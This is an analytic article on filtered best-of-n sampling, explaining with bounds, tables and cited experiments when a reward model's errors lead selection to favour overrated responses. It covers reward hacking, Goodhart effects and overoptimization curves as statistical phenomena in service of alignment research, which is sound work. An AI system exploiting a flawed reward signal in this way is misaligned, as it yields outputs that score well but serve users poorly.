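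If the designer uses the same pool of 254 responses for every prompt, easy prompts overshoot the target. On a prompt where p is 0.5, about 127 responses survive, twice the intended number, and ranking pressure is 3.85 nats. On a prompt where p is 0.05, about 13 survive and the pressure is 1.55 nats. With a pool of 64, the pressures were lower, at 2.48 and 0.34 nats. A fixed-survivor rule with m = 64 would hold the pressure at 3.17 nats on both prompts, and would take an average of 128 draws on the easier one and 1,280 on the harder one.

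The last two columns show how much the risk depends on the overrated response's pass rate. If it passes as often as the others, its chance of reaching the reward model depends on the number of survivors, which matches the prediction in the reply. If it always passes, the checks remove only its competitors. Its chance then depends only on N, so the 16 survivors from a pool of 64 are as risky as the 64 responses in plain best-of-64.

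### Total divergence and ranking pressure

Researchers who study overoptimization often plot true quality against KL divergence from the base model. For plain best-of-n, KL divergence measures how hard the method selects on the reward model's score, since all of the divergence comes from ranking. With a filter, part of the divergence comes from the filter instead of the reward model.

If a stack of checks accepts 4.2% of responses and the system returns a random survivor, its output is 3.17 nats from the base model, the same distance as for best-of-64. But the system never uses the reward model, so the reward model's errors can't affect the result, though errors in the checks can. Likewise, moving from plain best-of-64 to the filtered pool of 254 adds 1.37 nats of divergence but no ranking pressure. A designer who monitored only total divergence would see that as a large increase in the risk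 of overoptimization.

Ranking pressure is the better gauge of the two, but it measures only how strongly the score influences the choice among survivors. If the score were perfect, 3.17 nats of ranking pressure would only help. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors in the reward model from the strength of selection. Overoptimization requires such errors, and it occurs only when selection is strong enough for the damage they cause to outweigh the improvement in the score. Filtering can change both the strength of selection and the errors it acts on.

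### When the errors survive the checks

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a bound that shows how errors and pool size combine. They measure the reward model's error on a prompt by its mean square over the base model's responses:

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\right]$$

Here r̂ is the reward model's score and r* is the true quality, both between 0 and some maximum R. They then compare best-of-N with a reference method that achieves high true quality. Up to a constant factor, and once N is large enough, best-of-N falls short of the reference method by at most

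$$R\,\frac{C\,\ln(R/\varepsilon^2)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

C is the coverage coefficient, which is large if the reference method relies on responses that the base model rarely gives. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The second term, the penalty for trusting an imperfect score, grows with N.

The penalty follows from the last section's result that best-of-N makes any given response at most N times as likely. The mean squared error over the returned responses is therefore at most Nε², and the mean absolute error is at most the square root of that. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the same N-fold step with a different measure of error. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-N loses about √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors, so a tighter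 proof could not remove the penalty in general. In those cases the errors are on responses that the base model rarely produces, which only a large pool is likely to contain.

For filtered best-of-n, the filtered distribution takes the place of the base model and m takes the place of N. The penalty becomes √(mε²_pass), where ε²_pass is the mean squared error among passing responses. Filtering makes each of these 1/p times as likely, so

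$$\varepsilon^2_{\text{pass}}=\frac1p\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\,\mathbf 1\{y\text{ passes}\}\right]\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{p}$$

The two sides are equal if all of the reward model's error falls on the responses that pass the checks. In that worst case the penalty is √(mε²/p). Since m/p is N, this equals √(Nε²), the same as with no filter. If the errors are no larger among the survivors than in the base model's output, the penalty is at most √(mε²).

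Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the root-mean-square error is 0.02. Leaving out the unknown constant factor, the penalty for plain best-of-64 is 0.16. With the four checks and the same pool, the penalty is 0.08 if the survivors' errors are typical and 0.16 if they are as large as possible. Raising the pool to 254 samples doubles these figures to 0.16 and 0.32. The larger filtered pool could therefore have twice the penalty of plain best-of-64, even though the ranking pressure is the same.

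The filter also affects the first term of the bound. If the reference method's responses always pass the checks, they are 1/p times as common among survivors, so the coverage coefficient falls from C to pC. Dividing by m instead of N then gives pC/m, which is C/N again. Setting aside the logarithm, the bound for a fixed pool is therefore no worse with the checks than without them. (It leaves out one kind of loss. If the checks reject the best responses, no reference method that always passes can include them.)

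Ignoring the logarithm, if errors among survivors are typical, the pool size N that minimizes the bound is p^(−1/3) times the best N without checks. For p = 0.252, this is a factor of 1.6, while restoring the original number of survivors takes a factor of 4. With worst-case errors, the best N doesn't change. The exact factor shouldn't be taken too seriously, since it comes from minimizing an upper bound, but it is a reason to doubt that a stricter filter should always come with a proportionally larger pool.

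Huang and colleagues' bound is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about the errors beyond their mean square. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Apart from any constant offset in the scores, the winner among K candidates is then overrated on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

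where v plays the role of the error variance. For v = 1, this is 2.35 with 16 candidates, 2.88 with 64 and 3.33 with 254. The survivors are a subset of the pool, so the largest error among them can't exceed the largest error in the pool. Even in the worst case, then, 16 survivors from a pool of 64 have a limit of 2.88 rather than 2.35, an increase of 22%, while Huang and colleagues' penalty doubles. Which result is closer to the truth depends on how common extreme errors are. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats this as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect responses.

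### Are errors really larger among survivors?

A reward model's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it ranks survivors, the responses that pass the checks. Sriraman and Block measure error by how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from the base model is better. They prefer this to squared error because doubling every score changes the squared error without changing which response wins. When p is 0.252, only 6.35% of such pairs consist of two survivors. A reward model could therefore rank 95% of all pairs correctly and still get 79% of the survivor pairs wrong, if all its mistakes were on those pairs. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a designer should test the reward model on pairs of survivors.

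*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the closest measurement. They had GPT-4.1 write a scoring rubric for each of 1,000 prompts, used the rubrics to score pairs of responses, and compared the results with a judge model's preferences. The rubrics matched the judge's preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model, Qwen3-8B-Base, but on only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one, Qwen3-8B. Refining the rubrics on four pairs of very good responses raised agreement on the stronger model's pairs to 49.2%.

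This fits the idea that scoring is harder among good responses, but it doesn't show that the scoring errors are larger. Zhang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes, and two good responses will often satisfy the same criteria and tie. Good responses are also closer in quality, so an error of the same size reverses their order more often. And the two sets of pairs came from different models, not from one model's output before and after filtering.

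Shared blind spots are another reason to expect larger errors among survivors. A reward model trained much like one of the judges is likely to overrate the bad responses that fooled that judge. Afrin and Shihab analyse the related case of averaging several judges' scores, which reduces the judges' separate errors but not the errors they share. They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because all the judges may agree on a response they all overrate. Finding such errors takes some outside standard of quality, such as an exact test of correctness.

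Checks can also make the errors smaller. If the reward model overrates long answers, a length limit removes many of the responses it gets most wrong. In the three-response example, a check that always rejected the overrated response would raise the average quality of best-of-64 from 0.54 to almost exactly 0.9.

In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) filter the pool to keep only the answers that appear often, then rank those by reward. They prove that the worst-case loss of plain best-of-N grows with N until it reaches a constant, while the loss of their method has an upper limit that doesn't grow with N once the pool is large enough.

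The reason is that a large error on a common answer would raise the average error. If an answer has probability δ under the base model, its squared error has weight δ in the average ε², so that squared error can't be more than ε²/δ. Suppose the root-mean-square error ε is 0.02, as before, and every answer left after the filter has a probability of at least 0.05. Then none of these answers has an error above 0.09, and there are at most 20 different answers to rank, even in a pool of a million samples.

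Di and colleagues' filter works only when answers repeat, as the final numbers in mathematics problems do, and their proof assumes a single best answer. It wouldn't work on essays, where almost every response is unique. The filter also compares each answer with the rest of the pool. An ordinary check, such as a format rule or a unit test, is applied to each response separately and keeps rare responses that pass, so it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

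### When the survivors are too alike

Filtering can make the reward model less useful even if its errors stay the same size. Good checks remove many of the worst responses, so the remaining responses differ less in true quality. The errors then account for a larger share of the differences in score.

A normal model shows the size of the effect. Let the score be true quality plus an independent error, with variance a for quality and b for error. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, the expected maximum of m normal draws is their standard deviation times M_m, the expected maximum of m standard normal draws. M_m is about 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.34 for 64. The highest-scoring response therefore beats the average score by √(a + b) M_m. On average, a fraction a/(a + b) of that lead is real quality, and the rest is error:

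$$\text{quality gain}=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a+b}}\,M_m,\qquad \text{gap}=\frac{b}{\sqrt{a+b}}\,M_m$$

Each gain is relative to the average of the responses being ranked, and the gap is the gain in score minus the gain in quality. The error variance is 0.5 throughout the table, and the checks cut the variance of quality from 1 to 0.36.

| Responses ranked | Variance of quality | Score gain | Quality gain | Gap |
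|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, no checks | 1 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 64, no checks | 1 | 2.87 | 1.91 | 0.96 |
| 16 survivors | 0.36 | 1.64 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 64 survivors | 0.36 | 2.17 | 0.91 | 1.26 |

With 16 responses to rank in both cases, the narrower spread cuts the quality gain from 1.44 to 0.69 and raises the gap from 0.72 to 0.95. The share of the score gain that is real falls from 67% without checks to 42% among the survivors. Ranking pressure is the same in both cases because it depends on how many responses the reward model ranks, not on how much they differ.

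With the pool fixed at 64, adding the checks cuts ranking pressure from 3.17 to 1.80 nats, but the gap hardly changes, from 0.96 to 0.95. Suppose the stack works like a threshold on a noisy estimate of quality, accepting 25.2% of responses and leaving a variance of 0.36. The highest-scoring response among all 64 would then pass the checks about 93% of the time, so the filtered and unfiltered systems would usually return the same response, with the same error. If the checks tend to favour the responses that the reward model would have picked anyway, ranking pressure understates how much the reward model's errors can affect which response is chosen.

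The final answer can still be better when the gap is larger, because the survivors start from a higher average. With the threshold just described, their average quality is 1.16 above the base model's. Ranking adds 0.69, for a total of 1.85, compared with 1.44 for the best of 16 unfiltered responses. The normal approximation slightly underestimates the gain from ranking, since responses that clear a threshold have a longer upper tail than a normal curve. Without the approximation, ranking adds about 0.80 and the gap is about 0.88. The total is then just under 2.0, slightly better than the 1.91 from unfiltered best-of-64.

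The narrower spread does reduce the value of further draws. Without checks, going from 16 to 64 responses adds 0.47 to true quality. Among survivors, the same increase adds 0.22 to true quality and 0.31 to the gap between score and true quality, so more than half of the improvement in score is error. True quality still rises with every extra survivor in this model, because the errors are normally distributed, with the same spread for good and bad responses.

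## When does a bad survivor get the highest score?

Filtered best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the highest-scored bad survivor outscores the highest-scored good one. If 12 good and 4 bad responses survive the checks, the outcome depends only on the highest score among the 12 and the highest score among the 4.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) base a theory on this contest in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They consider problems whose answers are either right or wrong, apply no checks, and model the scores of correct and incorrect responses as separate distributions.

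### Small pools depend on averages, large ones on tails

Let g be the share of good responses, and c the chance that a random good response outscores a random bad one. With two responses to rank, the score matters only if one is good and the other bad, so the chance of returning a good one is

$$g^2+2g(1-g)c \;=\; g+g(1-g)(2c-1)$$

Going from one response to two therefore helps exactly when c is above one half. If both groups' scores are normally distributed, this means the good responses have the higher mean score.

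Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, the mathematics of the highest of many draws, to study the chance of returning a good response as the pool grows very large. This chance tends to 1 if the good scores have the stronger upper tail, to 0 if the bad scores do, and to something in between if the tails are closely matched. For normal scores, the group with the larger standard deviation has the stronger upper tail, whatever the means. If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher mean does.

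Combining the first step with the eventual limit gives four patterns for normal scores:

| Mean score of good responses | Spread of good scores | Accuracy as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Wider or equal | Rises towards 100% |
| Higher | Narrower | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Lower | Wider | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Lower | Narrower or equal | Falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues call the second pattern reward hacking. It is the dangerous one in practice, because the reward model would look good in a test on a small pool.

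Spread wins in the end because the highest of k normal draws is roughly

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the spread. A higher mean is a fixed head start, but the square root multiplies the spread, and it grows from 2.1 at 10 draws to 3.7 at 1,000.

Even when the good responses have the stronger tail, the error rate falls slowly as the number of draws grows. If the system could recognize every correct answer, its error rate would fall exponentially with the number of draws. With normal scores, it falls only as a power of that number. If the good scores have 1.3 times the spread of the bad ones, the exponent is 0.69, so ten times as many draws cut the error rate by a factor of about 5, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

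### The turnover formula

In the reward-hacking pattern, the best bad score eventually catches up with the best good one. Yano and colleagues estimate when by setting the two approximate maxima equal and ignoring any difference in the number of good and bad responses. With subscripts c for correct and w for wrong,

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln n}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad n^\star=\exp\left[\tfrac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}\right]$$

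The result is extremely sensitive to its inputs. With a mean gap of 1, the turnover is at 259 responses if the spread gap is 0.3 and at about 270,000 if it is 0.2.

In simulations with normal scores and single-draw success rates from 5% to 50%, all four patterns appeared where the theory predicted. Yano and colleagues also report that n* was close to the best pool size, but they caution that n* marks where the bad scores catch up with the good ones, not the exact optimum.

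### Real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues used the 10,000 responses per problem that Brown and colleagues had released. These responses covered 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a model that generated answers to it. Yano and colleagues scored the responses with six open reward models and simulated best-of-n by drawing from the stored responses 1,000 times for each n.

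They report score statistics for the six reward models on three datasets, 18 combinations in all. Correct responses had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect responses had the larger variance in 16. On individual problems, both conditions for the reward-hacking pattern, a higher mean for correct responses and a larger variance for incorrect ones, held in 71% of cases. In another 18%, correct responses had the higher mean but their variance was at least as large. In the remaining 11%, incorrect responses had the higher mean.

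Yet accuracy over all problems kept rising, from 32.6% at 32 responses to 37.3% at 8,192 with the smallest Skywork reward model. In the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, accuracy with the same model rose from 15.8% to 16.3% at 256 responses, then fell to 3.7% at 8,192. The pattern was similar with the largest Qwen-based Skywork model, where accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.5% overall but fell from 15.7% to 4.9% in the hacking cases.

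So many problems can meet the conditions without lowering the average partly because the turnover may lie far beyond the pool sizes tested. For answers from Llama 3 8B, putting the reported statistics into the formula gives a turnover of about 22 responses for the RAMO reward model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but roughly 25,000 for the largest Qwen-based Skywork model on MATH, a harder set.

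Another likely reason is that variance includes both tails of the distribution, but the highest score comes only from the upper one. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect responses were skewed towards low values for all six reward models, so much of their extra variance came from responses that scored too low to be selected. A normal distribution is symmetric, so it doesn't capture this skew. On MATH problems answered by Pythia 12B, the scores of incorrect responses were consistent with a normal distribution for only 9% to 45% of problems, depending on the Skywork model. The 71% figure is therefore better evidence that the conditions for reward hacking are common than that reward hacking itself is common.

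### Applying the theory to survivors

With checks in place, the contest is among m survivors, and g becomes the share of survivors that are good, which follows from the checks' true-accept and false-accept rates, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also derives. The two groups may now differ greatly in size, so the equation needs their separate counts:

$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\ln(mg)}=\mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\ln\bigl(m(1-g)\bigr)}$$

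Yano and colleagues also give this version, but they leave the correction out of their early-stopping rule because it hardly changed accuracy there. It can matter a great deal for responses that have survived good checks. Suppose good responses score 1 point higher than bad ones on average, with a spread of 1 for good responses and 1.3 for bad ones. If half the survivors are good, the estimated top score among bad survivors overtakes that among good ones at about 520 survivors. If 95% are good, this happens at about 11 million.

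That makes filtering look like near-complete protection, so it is worth checking against the exact probability. The winner is good if some good survivor outscores the other m − 1. Measuring z from the mean of the good scores,

$$P(\text{winner is good})=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} m\,g\,\varphi(z)\left[g\,\Phi(z)+(1-g)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z+1}{1.3}\right)\right]^{m-1}dz$$

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Numerical integration gives:

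| Survivors ranked | Winner is good, if half of survivors are | Winner is good, if 95% of survivors are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 16 | 71% | 97.9% |
| 64 | 69% | 97.6% |
| 520 | 61% | 96.6% |
| 3,500 | 50% | 94.9% |
| 100,000 | 27% | 88.9% |

The crossover underestimates the number of survivors at which a bad one becomes the more likely winner by a factor of 7 or 8. The true figures are about 3,500 survivors in the first case and about 90 million in the second. The error arises because the square-root approximation overstates the average maximum. For 259 standard normal draws it gives 3.33, while the actual average is about 2.8. The formula multiplies this overstatement by the spread, which favours the bad responses because their scores have the wider spread.

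Extra survivors start to do harm long before the crossover. Accuracy peaks at about 15 survivors in the first case and 11 in the second. By about 3,500 and 3,200 survivors respectively, the reward model's pick is no better than a random survivor. Raising the good share from 50% to 95% improves accuracy at every pool size and moves the crossover by a factor of 20,000, but it barely changes the point where ranking starts to lose its value.

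The reason is that a score gives only limited evidence that a response is good. With the bad mean at 0 and the good mean at 1, the evidence is strongest at a score of 2.45, which a good response is 2.7 times as likely to get as a bad one. At 4.65 the two are equally likely, and above that the bad response is more likely. These values don't depend on g. Only 5% to 7% of survivors score above 2.45, so when there are more than about 15 survivors, the winner usually scores above 2.45, where higher scores are weaker evidence of a good response.

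The loss is small for pools of ordinary size. Going from 16 survivors to 64 loses about 2 percentage points if half the survivors are good, and 0.3 if 95% are. In this example, the larger pool's main drawback is wasted computation.

### If passing changes the scores

The calculation assumes that bad responses that pass the checks score like other bad responses. This is reasonable if the checks test something that has little to do with the score, such as valid JSON, but doubtful if a check is a model judge that is biased toward the same style as the reward model.

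Suppose a judge accepts nearly all good responses and the 10% of bad ones it rates highest, and that its ratings of bad responses have a correlation of 0.3 with the reward model's scores. The bad survivors then have a mean score of 0.68, compared with 0 for all bad responses, and their spread is 1.25 instead of 1.3. The gap between the good and bad means shrinks from 1 to 0.32. If half the survivors are good, the crossover falls from about 520 to about 4.

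The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but comparing one good survivor with one bad one gives a result in the same direction. The good one scores higher 73% of the time if the judge's rating is unrelated to the score, about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.3, and about 46% at 0.5. At 0.5, the bad survivors have both a higher mean and a larger spread, so ranking is worse than picking at random as soon as there are two survivors to compare.

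The judge is still useful in these examples because it removes 90% of the bad responses, but the reward model is less able to tell the remaining bad responses from the good ones.

Selection can also help the designer, because a check such as a length limit may tend to reject the bad responses that the reward model overrates. At a correlation of −0.3, the mean gap widens to 1.68 and the crossover rises to about 13 billion. Two stacks with the same false-accept rate can therefore differ greatly in how likely a bad survivor is to get the highest score, and a designer can tell them apart only from the scores of bad responses that passed.

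### Checks that threshold a score

Many checks accept a response if a model scores it above a threshold. A designer who wants better survivors might raise the threshold and draw more samples to offset the lower pass rate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this works depends on the tail of the score's error.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" models the score as true quality plus an error that is independent of quality. If the error has a light tail (here, one that shrinks faster than any exponential) and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the responses that pass rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality falls back to that of the base model. The title refers to this second result and to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a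 good measure once it becomes a target.

Gui and colleagues prove the matching result for quality with an upper limit, and add a middle case. With normal errors, the quality of a response with an extreme score approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the quality levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

They explain this by comparing a good response and a bad one with the same high score. The good response needs less error to reach that score. With normal errors, each additional unit of error is rarer than the last, so needing one unit less is stronger evidence for the good response at higher scores. With Laplace errors, the strength of this evidence is the same at every score. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a high score is no longer evidence of quality.

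For example, suppose half of the responses have quality 0 and half have quality 1, and each score is the quality plus an error with a scale of 1. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is good. In the heavy-tailed case, the errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
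| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With the Student-t errors, a threshold of 2 accepts 13% of responses, and 74% of the accepted responses are good. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers the good share to 58%, even though the check accepts only 1 response in 800 and needs about 100 times as many draws per survivor. With normal errors, raising the threshold from 2 to 4 also makes acceptance rare, at 1 in 1,400, but the good share rises from 87% to 98%.

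Ranking by such a score has the same weakness, since drawing more survivors raises the winner's score just as a threshold does. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n with Student-t errors. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true quality began to fall within 512 candidates at every correlation between score and quality that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, which makes the errors almost normal, quality was still rising at 512. In theory, it must eventually fall there too, so a curve that rises throughout a test doesn't prove that the errors are harmless.

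### When the error depends on quality

The reassuring half of Kwa and colleagues' result assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they think real reward models probably violate this. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the errors are normal with mean zero at every level of quality. The score is exact for responses with quality above 1 or below −1, and has an error with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between.

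A score of 10 could then come from a response with quality 10, which has a 1 in 10^23 chance, or from a mediocre response with an error of 9 or more, which has a chance of a few in a million. Almost everything that clears a high threshold is therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of average quality at 0. It should be 1, because when the error is normal, the best of the mediocre responses are still the most likely to clear the threshold. Their point holds, though, because quality stops improving, whereas it would rise without limit if the error had the same distribution for every response.

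Gui and colleagues show that if the errors are normally distributed but vary most at one level of quality, best-of-n converges on that level, even if it is below average. Yano and colleagues' theory has the same effect with two grades of quality, when scores vary more among bad responses; here it extends to a continuous range. In one simulation where quality began to fall, the score's rank accuracy was still 0.83, so a standard test of the reward model would not have revealed the problem.

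To see whether real errors have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. Scores from Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did those from a smaller Pythia-based model on random text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found a best score of only 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof, and these models are now old. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the overoptimization found in earlier experiments is due more to dependence between error and quality than to heavy tails.

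### How fast the top score can rise

Heavy tails raise another worry, which is that a single absurdly high score could dominate everything. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, limit how fast best-of-n can raise the average score. They assume that the chance of a score beyond t in either direction is at most

$$2\exp\left(-(t/K)^{\theta}\right)$$

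for some scale K. A θ of 2 covers normal tails, 1 covers exponential tails, and anything below 1 allows heavier ones. They prove that the gain in average score from best-of-n is then at most of order

$$(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$$

At θ = 0.5, going from 64 responses to a million multiplies this expression by 11. Growth can be faster with a power-law tail. For example, if scores follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the top score grows roughly as the cube root of n, so the same increase multiplies it by about 25. The bound from Zhang, Li and colleagues does not cover power laws.

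Within the class, the bound rules out one failure that is possible in reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that under a heavy-tailed reward, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence, by occasionally producing extremely overrated responses. Best-of-n can't do this, because it makes no response more than n times as likely as before.

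The protection also applies to filtered pools, because the best survivor never scores higher than the best response in the whole pool. A limit of order (ln N)^(1/θ) therefore holds whichever responses the checks select.

But the bound applies to the reward model's score, not true quality, so a slow rise in score can come entirely from error. Errors with tails like exp(−t^θ), with θ below 1, satisfy the bound, yet their tails are heavy enough for Kwa and colleagues' theorem and Gui and colleagues' return to the average to apply. The winner's score can then keep rising slowly as the number of survivors grows, while its true quality falls back to that of a survivor picked at random.

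## What have experiments found as the number of candidates grows?

Most experiments that increase the number of candidates use no checks. Every response survives, so the survivor count m equals the pool size, and the results show how a reward model performs as it ranks more responses. Fewer experiments, mostly on code, both filter and rank the responses.

### The gold-model experiments of 2022

Collecting human judgements on thousands of responses per prompt is very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then ran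 best-of-n against each proxy and recorded the gold score of the selected response.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000. They then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats from the base model, and it predicted the new results well.

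The formula implies that the gain changes slowly near its peak. The gain is highest at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If a proxy's gold score peaks at n = 64, the gain is 94% of its maximum at n = 16, 87% at n = 1,000 and 40% at n = 60,000, and it reaches zero at about n = 890,000. Missing the best n by a factor of four in either direction therefore lowers the gain only slightly on average, although results on single prompts can be much worse than the average.

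Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A larger base model gained less from selection because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

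Gao and colleagues also trained models against the same proxies with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score, and far more before the gold score fell. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize, since a change unrelated to the reward adds divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. A filter can be such a change, so their curve applies to filtered best-of-n only if it uses ranking pressure instead of total divergence, with α and β fitted to the candidates that pass the filter.

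The fall in gold score also rules out the earlier model, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed and quality never falls. Gao and colleagues note that either the errors must follow a different distribution or error and quality must be dependent.

### How much training data a larger pool needs

The 2022 experiments left the effect of training data without a clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, K the permitted KL divergence, and σ the spread of true quality. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

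$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2\kappa M)\}}$$

where κ is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Performance therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and ln M.

The K in the formula comes from a general limit. If quality is normally distributed, moving K nats away from a model that ignores quality can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). For best-of-64 that is 2.52σ, not far above the 2.34σ that a perfect ranking would achieve. The M appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2κM of those are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so at best they allow picking the top one of about 2κM.

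Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to label the comparisons. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192.

With clean labels, the square root of ln M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak. It fitted better than plain ln M for the two larger proxy sizes and about equally well for the smallest. When random noise flipped a third of the labels, plain ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest size. Each fit used only ten trained proxies, so the evidence that the peak grows slowly is much stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of that growth. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold raises the square root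 of ln M by only 40%.

These fits test only the part of the formula that relates the peak to M. The theory also assumes that quality is normally distributed, but Aouad and colleagues examined gold scores on four prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed towards low values.

They advise letting K grow in step with ln(κM). Best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, so n can grow in proportion to the training data. Under a looser reading of their bounds, n can grow only as the square root of the data. Depending on the reading, ten times as many comparisons would support between three and ten times as many candidates.

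The same argument applies to checks, at least those unrelated to quality, such as a length limit on prompts where length doesn't matter. If only a fraction p of responses pass, only a fraction p of the relevant training responses are still candidates, so κ becomes κp and the data term falls by ln(1/p). In the running example the data term falls by 1.38 nats, almost exactly as much as ranking pressure falls when the pool stays at 64. Drawing 254 responses to get 64 survivors would restore the ranking pressure but not the lost training data. To make up for that loss, on this theory, the designer would also need about four times as many comparisons, or comparisons made between survivors.

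### Correcting for unfamiliar responses

Reward models tend to make larger errors on responses unlike their training data, and large pools contain more of these responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* describes a method that penalizes unfamiliar responses. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's predictions are worse on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward score, then selects the candidate with the highest corrected score.

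The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate pools of 1 to 512 answers and a reward model called OASST to rank them. True quality was measured by whether the answers were correct. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning problems (BigBench-Hard). The network that measures unfamiliarity was trained only on GSM8K.

| Task | Reward model: best, then at 512 | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
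|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the correction recovered more than the whole loss, so accuracy at 512 candidates was higher than the reward model alone reached at any pool size. On the other two tasks, it recovered a little over half the loss. The correction didn't fully stop the decline on any task, and even on GSM8K, corrected accuracy ended 1.5 points below its peak.

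The last column shows that on both harder tasks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar response worked best. So the reward model made the choice of response worse on those tasks, and the penalty helped partly by outweighing it.

One published example suggests that some of the gain may come from demoting answers in the wrong format. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. That answer also didn't end in the format the prompt asked for, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A simple format check would have rejected it before ranking. The comparison didn't include such a check, so it is unclear how much of the improvement one could deliver, particularly on BigBench-Hard, where an accuracy of 1.7% seems too low to be explained by bad reasoning alone.

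Huang and colleagues had earlier tested a different cautious method, which keeps the whole output distribution close to the base model instead of penalizing individual responses. On GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of their method did not decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* calls that method too conservative because it often fails to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

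### Choosing when to stop

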